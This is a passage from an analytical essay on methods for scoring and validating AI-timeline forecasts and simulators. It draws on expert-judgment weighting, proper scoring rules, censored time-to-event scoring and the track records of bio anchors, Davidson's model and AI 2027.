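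Much of this evidence relies on numerical scores from the HCR-20, a practice its manual advises against. In *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20*, Challinor, Ogundalu and colleagues (2021) found that 92% of 191 studies of version 2 had used numerical scores, and only 21% had examined the overall judgment. This helps the comparison with simulators, because judged inputs combined by a fixed formula are closer to a simulator than a clinician's overall impression is. But version 3, from 2013, also asks assessors to describe scenarios of how violence might come about, which is the step most like writing an AI scenario. None of the 21 studies of version 3 had tested this step.

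### Scoring experts with seed questions

Unlike violence researchers, who can wait to see what released people do, risk analysts often can't wait for the event that concerns them, such as a volcanic eruption or a dam failure. In 1988, the mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed a way around this, now called the classical model. The analyst asks experts the questions of interest along with seed questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the seed questions, but the analyst does or soon will. Each expert's performance on the seed questions determines how much weight their other answers get. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe the method as a key aid to decisions during the eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat from 1995 to 2018.

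Experts usually answer each question with a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above. The first score, statistical accuracy, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these proportions by at least as much as this expert did. With n seed questions, and with sᵢ for the observed and pᵢ for the expected share in each of the four intervals, the analyst calculates

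2n × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and looks up the probability of a value at least that large in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The second score, informativeness, rewards narrow ranges. It is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of the whole scale that each interval covers. The weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose statistical accuracy is below a threshold get no weight at all.

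Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions about percentages, and for simplicity each gives the same three percentiles every time.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True values in the four intervals | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.68 | 0.0018 |
| Informativeness | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.0021 |
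| Weight without a threshold | 98.7% | 1.3% |

B's ranges are a third as wide as A's, and B's informativeness is five times higher. But B's ranges should have contained nine of the ten true values and contained only four, so B gets almost no weight. Suppose A gives the Automated Coder a 40% chance of arriving before 2030 and B gives it 90%. Equal weights would produce a forecast of 65%, while the performance weights produce 41%.

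The penalty grows quickly with each miss. If four true values had fallen outside B's ranges, two on each side, B's statistical accuracy would have been 0.10 and B's weight would have been 43%. Two questions out of ten can therefore change an expert's weight from almost half to almost zero.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them, but this tested only fit, because the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to score the forecasts. Colson and Cooke therefore also set the weights on 80% of the seed questions, scored the combined forecast on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. On this test, performance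 weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would have a probability of about 0.001.

Performance weights typically gave a combined score 3.4 times that of equal weights on the questions used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times on new questions. The remaining gain came from narrower ranges, since statistical accuracy on new questions was slightly worse than with equal weights. The method also needs enough seed questions. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with only 20% to 40% of them, performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 19 or 20 of the 33 studies, which could easily be luck.

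Critics had found weaker support for performance weights. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which was not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they extended the analysis to 40.

Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, so the combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert look four times as good as the second, so their weights become 0.8 and 0.2. The forecast for the missing toss is then 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68% heads, although the toss was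 a tail. Removing a head causes the opposite error. Over ten tosses, these errors make the combined forecast look about 100 times worse than it is.

The bias is real, and larger test sets reduce it. But Cooke invented the method and co-wrote the most favourable analysis. In violence research, a meta-analysis of 104 samples found that studies by a tool's designers reported about twice the predictive validity of independent studies, according to ACSOL's *Risk assessment tools plagued by ‘authorship bias,’ study finds*, which a US campaign group republished. Different teams' cross-validation programs for Cooke's method also gave conflicting results, which Colson and Cooke call disturbing. An independent team with its own checked program could help settle the dispute.

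A deeper limitation is that usually nobody learns the answers to the target questions, which Colson and Cooke acknowledge is why analysts needed expert judgment. The cross-validation therefore shows only that skill on some seed questions carries over to other seed questions, and analysts have to assume that it also carries over to the target questions.

### How AI forecasting compares

Both fields had many similar cases, outcomes within a few years, a fixed procedure, and scoring that did not depend on the forecasters' opinions.

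| | Violence risk | Cooke's panels | AI futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar cases | Thousands of released people | 7 to 17 seed questions in each of 33 studies | Many benchmark results, but only one arrival of each major milestone |
| Time to outcome | About four years on average | Known already, or soon | Months for benchmarks, unknown for milestones |
| Fixed procedure | Version 2 of the HCR-20 stayed in use from 1997 to 2013 | Same scoring rules across studies | The AI Futures Model changed twice within a year |
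| Independent scoring | Records of violence, often coded by people who had not seen the ratings | A formula applied to known answers | METR and company accounts for near-term quantities, but no agreed test for an Automated Coder |

Short-range AI forecasts meet most of these conditions, or could if modellers left their models unchanged for long enough. Forecasts of the major milestones do not meet the first or last condition.

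The HCR-20 also shows why a fixed version matters. *Identifying Causal Risk Factors for Violence among Discharged Patients* reports that researchers could not validate version 3 over 12 months in patients discharged from medium-security units in the UK, and that it did worse than version 2 had in earlier studies. The revision was meant to make the tool more useful in practice. Differences between the patient groups may explain part of the result, but version 2's record evidently did not guarantee that version 3 would succeed.

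AI modellers could copy one part of this research without waiting for any outcome. An organiser could give several qualified people the same evidence and definitions, ask each to set the AI Futures Model's parameters independently, and measure how closely they agree. The three forecasters who publish dates from the model don't provide this test, because they discuss their estimates together. If independent raters agreed on present coding uplift but not on how fast AI's research taste improves, readers would know which outputs depend on who supplied the numbers. Raters could agree and all be wrong, but wide disagreement would show that most of them are wrong.

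### Seed questions for AI

A good seed question for an AI simulator would have an answer that the experts don't know and that arrives within months, and it would call for the same kind of judgment as one of the model's inputs. Here are some possibilities:

| Input to the simulator | Possible seed question | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Present coding uplift | How large a speedup did a finished but unpublished trial find? | Whether the trial's tasks resemble work at a leading AI company |
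| Growth of time horizons | What 80% time horizon will METR report for a company's next model? | Whether the trend continues once AI does most of the research |
| Revenue of the leading company | What will its revenue be next quarter? | How much revenue would go with automated coding |
| Spread of research taste among people | How much better did the best researchers do than the median in a new evaluation? | Whether the evaluation measures taste in real research |
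| Improvement of AI's research taste | How often will the next model pick the more successful of two completed experiments? | How taste improves beyond the human level |

The AI Futures Project could have used the fourth kind. If Lifland and other forecasters had given percentiles before they saw P-Zero Research's evaluation, its results would have tested their judgment as well as informed it.

One strong model release could push time horizons, revenue and benchmark scores above every expert's 95th percentile in the same month. Cooke's statistical accuracy score treats the questions as independent, so it would count that one surprise against an expert several times. Organisers would have to spread the questions over different dates and kinds of evidence.

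It is unclear whether skill on these questions would carry over to unprecedented events, but there is a reasonable case that failure would. Someone whose ranges for next quarter's results are far too narrow is probably overconfident in general, and is unlikely to be better calibrated about superintelligence, which nobody has seen. Poor calibration is also common. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate on questions from their own fields. Until somebody tests AI forecasters this way, it would be rash to assume that they do better.

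Success on seed questions carries over less reliably. Two experts who are equally accurate about next year's benchmarks and revenue would get the same weight, even if they disagreed completely about how fast AI's research taste will improve. Research taste hardly affects progress until AI does most of the research. The fifth kind of seed question comes closest to testing this disagreement, but only for AI that is still worse than people at choosing experiments.

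Seed questions test the people who supply the numbers, but not the simulator's equations. If the equations rule out a plateau in coding uplift, the simulator cannot forecast one, even with inputs from a perfectly calibrated panel. An organiser can partly address this by scoring the simulator on the same questions as the experts. Its forecast of next quarter's time horizon also has a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, so the same scoring formulas apply.

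## Scoring forecasts before the main outcome arrives

Seed questions and other short-range forecasts are useful only if someone scores them with a rule that rewards honest probabilities. With a small change, such rules can also score a forecast of when an event will happen before it does. For example, each month without an Automated Coder counts slightly against the forecasters who expected one by then.

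### Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared penalty from the coherence example, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A 90% forecast scores 0.11 if the event happens and 2.30 if it doesn't.

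Both are proper scoring rules. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely but reports p expects a Brier score of

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)²,

which is smallest at p = 0.7. The plain distance between p and y looks just as reasonable but isn't proper. Under that rule an honest 70% has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a false claim of certainty has one of 0.30, so a contest scored this way would pay people to exaggerate.

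Over enough forecasts, any proper rule ranks a perfect forecaster first. But *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) points out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. For example, suppose one simulator gives nine events a 99% chance and a tenth 1%, another gives all ten 65%, and all ten happen. The first simulator has the better Brier score (0.098 against 0.123) but the worse logarithmic score (0.47 against 0.43), because the logarithmic score penalizes its one confident miss much more heavily.

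*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends always including the logarithmic score. That seems right for AI forecasts, where the worst mistake is probably to dismiss something that then happens. But an outcome that appears in none of a simulator's 1,000 runs gets a probability of zero, and the logarithmic penalty is infinite if that outcome occurs. Organisers should therefore set a minimum probability, such as 1%, before the contest starts.

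### Calibration, discrimination and skill

An average Brier score mixes two abilities. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a standard way to separate them:

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, which the AUC also measures. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, so it is the same for every forecaster.

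For example, suppose a forecaster sorts ten events into five likely and five unlikely ones. Four of the likely events and one of the unlikely events happen. Half of all the events happen, so uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The score then depends on the probabilities the forecaster assigned to the two groups.

| Probabilities given | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
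| 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 50% for everything | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The last row is perfectly calibrated and useless. Good calibration is therefore not enough to make a simulator worth consulting.

Skill is the improvement over a baseline, usually calculated as 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score). Against a baseline that gives every event a 50% chance, the first row has a skill of 36%. If a trend line had scored 0.15 on the same ten events, the forecasts' skill against it would be −7%. A weak baseline can make almost any simulator look skilful, so the modeller should use the best simple method available as the baseline and name it in advance.

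### A score for a whole distribution

Simulators usually return a distribution of dates. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is the Brier score added up over every possible deadline:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability of arrival by date x, y is the actual date, and the second term is 1 once the event has happened and 0 before that. With yearly deadlines the integral becomes a sum. Here the milestone arrives during 2029:

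| Deadline (end of year) | Forecast probability of arrival by then | Arrived? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| 2028 | 50% | No | 0.25 |
| 2029 | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| 2030 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 2031 | 100% | Yes | 0.00 |

The total is 0.42 years. A forecaster who had named 2028 with certainty would score 1 year, because the CRPS of a single-date forecast is the size of its error.

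*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* objects that the CRPS favours outcomes near the middle of a forecast, even if the forecaster gave them little or no probability. For example, someone might give superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 50% chance of arriving in 2035. If it arrived in 2031, the forecast would get the same CRPS as if it had arrived in 2027, but its logarithmic score would be infinitely bad. Using both scores takes little extra work and guards against this problem.

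### Scoring a date that nobody has reached

Suppose simulator A gave a 10% chance that a milestone would have arrived by now, simulator B gave 60%, and it hasn't arrived. A gave 90% to what happened and B gave 40%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25 in favour of A. Someone who started with even odds between them should now be about 69% confident in A. The logarithmic scores, 0.105 for A and 0.916 for B, carry the same information, because their difference, 0.811, is the natural logarithm of 2.25.

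Statisticians call such an outcome right-censored, because observation stopped before the event. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) sets out how to score it properly. The forecaster gets the usual logarithmic score for the date if the event happens before the cut-off τ, and −ln(1 − F(τ)) if it doesn't. For the CRPS, the scorer stops the integral at τ. If the milestone in the table had still not been reached by the end of 2028, the forecast would have scored 0.29 so far. The forecasting platform Metaculus similarly scores dates beyond a question's range like a yes-or-no question, using the probability placed outside that range.

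Scoring only the events that have already happened, as people do when they list which of a forecaster's predictions came true, can rank a biased forecaster above a correct one. Taggart and colleagues show this with 10,000 simulated products and five invented forecasters who predict when each product will fail. Two of the forecasters have the same information, but one uses it correctly and the other always expects failure too early. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. On those products alone, the forecaster with the early bias scored 0.237 and the correct one 0.315, where lower is better. With the CRPS cut off properly at 6 or 12 months, the correct forecaster came first. Scoring only the AI milestones that have been reached will likewise favor forecasters who expected everything soon.

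Even published scoring rules can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) found that the survival-CRPS, which Avati and colleagues proposed for censored data in 2020, is not proper. It penalizes probability placed after the cut-off if the event happens before then, but drops that penalty if the event is still pending. Forecasters can therefore improve their expected scores by giving earlier dates than they believe.

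#### What the score leaves open

The 69% compares A only with B. Until the milestone arrives, the forecaster who gave it the lowest probability of arriving by now always leads, so a third forecaster who said it would never arrive would be slightly ahead of A, with a ratio of 1 / 0.9 = 1.11.

The score also depends only on probabilities up to the cut-off. Today's score would be the same whether A gave 95% or 11% to arrival by next year. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, that such scores can identify the right distribution only over the period in which people could have observed the event.

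A lead can also disappear quickly. If A had given the milestone a 5% chance of arriving in the coming year and B had given it 20%, and it then arrived that year, the whole record would favour B by 4 to 1. The ranking also reversed in Taggart and colleagues' experiment, although the forecasts stayed the same. One forecaster had more information but always expected failure too late, and another had less information but used it correctly. The first scored better with a cut-off at 6 months (0.380 against 0.440, where lower is better) but worse with one at 12 months (0.943 against 0.920).

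The August 2026 forecasts for the Automated Coder, though since revised, show how slowly this evidence builds up. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that it would arrive by November 2027. Linear interpolation between Lifland's published percentiles gives about 16%. If it had not arrived by the end of that month, after fifteen months of waiting, the likelihood ratio in Lifland's favor would be 0.84 / 0.50, or about 1.7. That would move even odds between the two forecasts to 63% for Lifland's.

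Forecasters should publish percentiles or whole distributions, because Taggart and colleagues prove that no method of scoring forecasts before the outcome arrives works for a mean date. For example, moving 1% of the probability from 2030 to the year 3000 delays the mean by almost ten years, but nothing observed before 2030 could distinguish the two forecasts.

Jonkers and colleagues' method for uncertain cut-offs also assumes that, given what the forecaster knew, the time when observation stops is independent of when the event would have happened. An agreed pause in AI development could easily break this assumption, since governments are most likely to impose one when a dangerous milestone looks close. Treating the pause as an ordinary end of observation would then be unfair to forecasters who expected the milestone soon.

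### Leading indicators

Forecasts can be scored early using leading indicators, which are quantities that can be measured before the final outcome and should move with it. For the Automated Coder, these include time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. Using them to compare simulators requires assuming that the simulator that is more accurate on the indicator will also be more accurate on the outcome.

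*Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a case where forecasts could plausibly be scored early. Traders bet on whether the world will be at least 2 degrees warmer in a hundred years. One expects 0.05 degrees of warming a year and another expects 0.01. Ten years of thermometer readings would largely settle which trader has the better model, and the market price would shift long before the century ended. But this works only if information "trickles out over time", and ten years of election results would be little help in predicting who will win an election in 2100.

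AI progress is somewhere between the two. Coding uplift may rise steadily towards the threshold for an Automated Coder, as temperature does in the example. But if progress stalled at the last few tasks AI couldn't do, years of good uplift forecasts would not have shown that the stall was coming.

A bridging assumption limits how much indicator results can support a long-range forecast. Suppose the results favour simulator A by 10 to 1, and A's long-range forecast started at even odds. Its probability rises to 91% if the assumption holds and stays at 50% if it fails. Someone who gives the assumption a 50% chance, and learns nothing new about it from the results, should average the two and give A's forecast about 70%. A thousand times as much indicator data would raise the 91% to nearly 100%, but the average could not exceed 75% without new evidence about the assumption itself.

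The best indicators are those on which the rival simulators' forecasts differ most and which are part of the mechanism that is supposed to produce the final outcome. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes good proxies for long-run outcomes as "elusive". The third stage of the AI Futures Model is an extreme case, since current data leave it almost untested.

### Forty forecasts that count as three

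A simulator can produce forecasts for dozens of benchmarks, and a good score on 40 of them sounds convincing. But benchmark results tend to rise together, so the formula for experts with correlated errors applies here too. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of 0.3, the 40 forecasts are worth

40 / (1 + 39 × 0.3) = 3.1.

independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/0.3, or 3.3.

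Correlation between questions can turn a convincing result into a weak one. Suppose a simulator beats the baseline by an average of 0.10 on the Brier score, and the advantage varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.25. With 40 independent questions, the standard error is 0.04, so the advantage is 2.5 standard errors and unlikely to be luck. If the 40 questions are so correlated that they provide only as much information as three independent ones, the standard error is 0.14, and the advantage could easily be luck.

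A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, estimates in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* that it takes about 100 unique questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. If errors were equally correlated across every pair of questions, no number of questions could provide as much information as 100 independent ones unless that correlation was below 0.01.

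As with seed questions, the remedy is to spread the forecasts out. If the 40 forecasts came in ten groups of four, with a correlation of 0.3 inside each group and none between groups, they would carry as much information as 21 independent forecasts. Comparing two simulators on identical questions also helps, because a surprise that worsens both scores equally cancels out. The relevant correlation is then between the *differences* in their scores, and it may be much smaller, but it should not be assumed to be zero.

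### Do the forecasts move too much?

Another test needs no outcome. Rational forecasters can't know beforehand in which direction they will revise a probability, since if they knew, they should already have revised it. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) shows that, for a rational forecaster, expected movement therefore equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at certainty.

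Two coin tosses show why. The chance of two heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is a tail, it falls to zero, for a movement of 0.0625. If the first toss is a head, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, for a movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

Suppose a forecaster's probability for the Automated Coder by 2030 goes from 0.5 to 0.2, back to 0.5 and up to 0.8. Each step is 0.3, so movement is 3 × 0.09 = 0.27. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.16, a reduction of 0.09. The forecast has moved three times as much as that reduction would justify on average.

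For a single step from p to p′, movement minus reduction works out as

(2p − 1)(p − p′).

If p equals the average of the values that p′ might take, this excess averages zero. In the example, the two steps that start at 0.5 contribute nothing, so the whole excess of 0.18 comes from the return from 0.2 to 0.5. The test therefore detects forecasts that tend to drift back towards 50%.

One such path proves little, because the equality holds only on average and a rational forecaster can receive contradictory news. For a question that starts at 50% and resolves, Augenblick and Rabin show that rational updating would produce total movement above 2.69 at most 5% of the time. The path above would reach only 0.91 even if the event then failed to happen. A single path also can never show that a forecaster moved too little. Their main test pools many paths, and they suggest using enough to reach a total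 movement of at least 3, which would take about a dozen paths like this one.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) tests whether forecasts move more than the accompanying drop in uncertainty justifies. Forecasts from more than three thousand people in a geopolitical tournament moved 20% too much, while prices in a large sports betting market moved by about the right amount. An algorithm that forecast baseball games moved slightly too little, so calculating a forecast by formula doesn't guarantee that it will pass the test. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. New models and benchmark results give AI forecasters a steady supply of weak evidence, so some excess movement in their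 forecasts wouldn't be surprising.

The test cannot use predicted arrival dates, which are what AI forecasters most often publish. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no sequence of expected values, however much it swings, can be shown to be irrational without also knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. The same problem arises with medians. A date that moves from 2027 to 2031 and back is therefore not by itself a sign of bad reasoning, though critics sometimes treat it as one. To make the test possible, modellers would have to publish, at every update, the probability of arrival by one fixed date, such as the end of 2030.

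Passing the test would still not show that a forecaster is accurate. A forecaster who updates perfectly on a mistaken theory would pass until the outcome is known, and so would one who ignores the news and never changes a forecast.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good records into two separate groups and paying each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other group to try to forecast accurately, their best strategy is to do the same.

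One study tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as Covid cases and oil prices, for the end of that month. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes (ordinary scoring), another for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. On a measure that used all five percentiles people had given, reciprocal scoring did somewhat worse than ordinary scoring (−0.51 against −0.61) but still beat the control group.

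The method therefore gets people to make an effort, but it may not find the truth on long-range questions, because it rewards a shared error as much as a shared correct answer. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who win only if they agree on how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. The forecasters win whether they all say zero or all say 500 million. The team argues that one participant who is known to work hard can pull the others towards the careful answer. Its model also assumes that each person's information is independent and centred on the truth.

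That assumption is doubtful because AI forecasters read the same papers and each other's posts. A forecaster might believe the Automated Coder will arrive in 2033 but expect the other group's median to be 2028. Under a squared penalty, they expect to lose 25 points by reporting 2033 and none by reporting 2028. If they care about the truth a quarter as much as about the prize, their best report is 2029. The organiser then sees near-agreement and never learns that the forecaster disagreed.

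Private information has the same effect. Karger and colleagues reply that if each person in a team of 50 has an independent 10% chance of finding some fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. That argument works for an obscure newspaper article but not for results that an AI company keeps secret, because everyone outside the company misses those for the same reason.

The choice of panel can matter even more. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that specialists in a forecasting tournament were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. Under reciprocal scoring, the "correct" answer would depend on which group served as the panel. The method is a reasonable way to reward careful long-range forecasts today,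 but a simulator that scores well on it has only matched a panel's opinion.

### Accuracy over decades

Direct evidence on long-range forecasts is scarce. Open Philanthropy says old forecasts are hard to check because many were too vague, and because the data needed to judge them may no longer exist or may never have been public. AI forecasts already have this problem, since METR has changed the tasks it uses to measure time horizons.

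*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored one of the few usable sets of long-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other educated forecasters which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

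| Average Brier score over all three ranges | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The specialists' proliferation forecasts also beat a baseline set in hindsight from how often such changes actually occurred. Both groups were well calibrated, and the specialists' advantage came almost entirely from discrimination, meaning they were better at picking out the countries that would go nuclear. Expertise made no significant difference to the forecasts about borders.

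Accuracy fell on both topics as the forecast horizon lengthened. The average Brier score rose by about 0.002 for each extra year on proliferation and 0.005 on borders. Errors grew more slowly on proliferation, where specialists had an advantage. This slightly supports the bridging assumption, though two topics are far too few to establish a rule.

The evidence is weaker than it appears from the significance tests. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The probability scale had steps of 10 points, and 65% of the answers were zero. The main comparison treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate observations, but the same countries appear at 5, 10 and 25 years. Only three countries changed status, and Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 followed India's within weeks. Because the forecasts are correlated, the effective sample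 must be much smaller than 126.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and say they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance. Nuclear status and borders rarely change, so a forecast of "no change" is usually right. AI capabilities change every few months, and the milestones that simulators forecast have never occurred. The study refutes the claim that forecasting 25 years ahead is always hopeless, but it gives little reason to expect forecasts about AI to succeed.

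Its questions about nuclear war are a closer parallel to forecasts of an AI catastrophe. Proliferation specialists gave nuclear war a lower probability than the other forecasters did, and they scored better because no war occurred in 25 years. That would have happened whether they had judged the risk correctly or were merely lucky. If a war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, their logarithmic score would have been worse, at 3.21 against 2.63 for the others.

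## How AI simulators have performed so far

By early December 2026, none of the main milestones whose dates these simulators forecast had occurred. Their track record therefore consists of inputs that people have since measured, near-term predictions whose dates have passed, and one output of the AI Futures Model that an outside estimate contradicted within three months.

### Biological anchors and Davidson's model

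Cotra set the inputs of the biological anchors model in 2020. GPT-3, which had used the most compute of any AI at the time, had taken about 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train. Cotra projected the growth of effective compute based on how much companies would spend, how fast computing would get cheaper and how fast algorithms would improve. To estimate how much effective compute a human-level system would need, Cotra took a weighted average of five guesses.

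Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that Cotra got the first two about right and the third badly wrong. She projected that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the measured figure is about 3 times. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, also co-wrote AI 2027, but the measurements come from Epoch AI.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other main component. Her chief source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not yet optimise for it directly, as they can for a narrow task with a clear benchmark. The adjustment was reasonable, but it made the estimate worse. Later research found that the apparent speed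 of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and is faster on hard tasks such as frontier AI.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Astral Codex Ten gives Cotra's median requirement as 10³⁵ operations, 12 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 used. Suppose physical compute for training grows 3.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI measured. If algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, effective compute grows 4.7-fold a year and reaches the requirement in about 18 years. If they improve 3-fold a year, it takes less than 12, so this one neglected input moves the date by about six years even if all the others are correct.

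Davidson's model had the same weakness. According to Astral Codex Ten, adding AI's effect on AI research moved the median from 2053 to 2043, which still looks late to most forecasters today. In 2025 John Crox published a report card on the model, in which he replaced two of its inputs.

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
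| New estimate of what AI can already automate | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Measured growth in effective compute had been about 12-fold a year, while the original interactive model assumed about 2.5-fold. Algorithms account for a factor of roughly 2.3 of that gap, so physical computing must also have grown about twice as fast as the model assumed. Training runs had also become longer, which both Cotra and Davidson had ignored.

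The other change is a judgment by Crox, who estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, from a plausible range of 1% to 10%, and admitted that the figure was hard to ground in data. This estimate cut the forecast's computation requirement for full automation about 5,000-fold. It moved the date further than all the new measurements did, so the updated forecast depends on judgment as much as the original did.

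Neither median has failed yet, because the years around 2050 and 2040 have not come. Both look late because one input was measurably wrong and because informed opinion has moved toward earlier dates. Cotra had moved to 2040 by 2022, and in November 2026 she wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Nobody has tested the requirement of 10³⁵ operations. The case shows that most of a model's measurable inputs can be roughly right and its author can still abandon the resulting date within two years.

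### AI 2027's predictions for 2025

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, contained many numbers that can be checked against events. It gave no probabilities for them, so nobody can compute a Brier score. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario" rather than as a median forecast. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The team therefore expected events to run somewhat slower than the story.

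In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured how much slower progress was than in the AI 2027 scenario. For each quantity, they estimated a pace multiplier, where 1 means that progress kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it went half as fast. OpenAI's market valuation is a rough example. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had valuations of $500 billion in June, about two months later, but OpenAI reached that level in October, after about six months, so its pace was roughly a third of the scenario's.

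| Quantity | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Pace of 1 | 1.04 or 0.66, depending on the curve |
| AI's speedup of software research | Pace of 1 | Behind |

The scenario's SWE-bench prediction was less accurate than a forecast of no change. It missed by 10.5 points, while predicting that the best score would stay at its starting level of 72% would have missed by 2.5. The scenario's revenue prediction was slightly too low.

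The two figures for the time horizon come from the faulty graph described earlier. Progress went at 0.66 of the predicted pace when measured against the published curve, and at 1.04 when measured against a central run of the April 2025 model. The second comparison tests the model's equations more fairly, but only the first uses a curve that readers could see in advance.

#### Which average?

Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that progress on the quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They grouped the predictions into categories before averaging, which gave 58% to 66%, depending on the type of average. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They published both sets of results but considered the ungrouped averages a worse indicator.

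The choice affects the forecast date. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months take 32, so this takeoff starts in December 2027. At 58% it starts in April 2028, and at 84% in May 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing and staff to grow more slowly, and used the AI Futures Model to allow for that. Their adjusted takeoff ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

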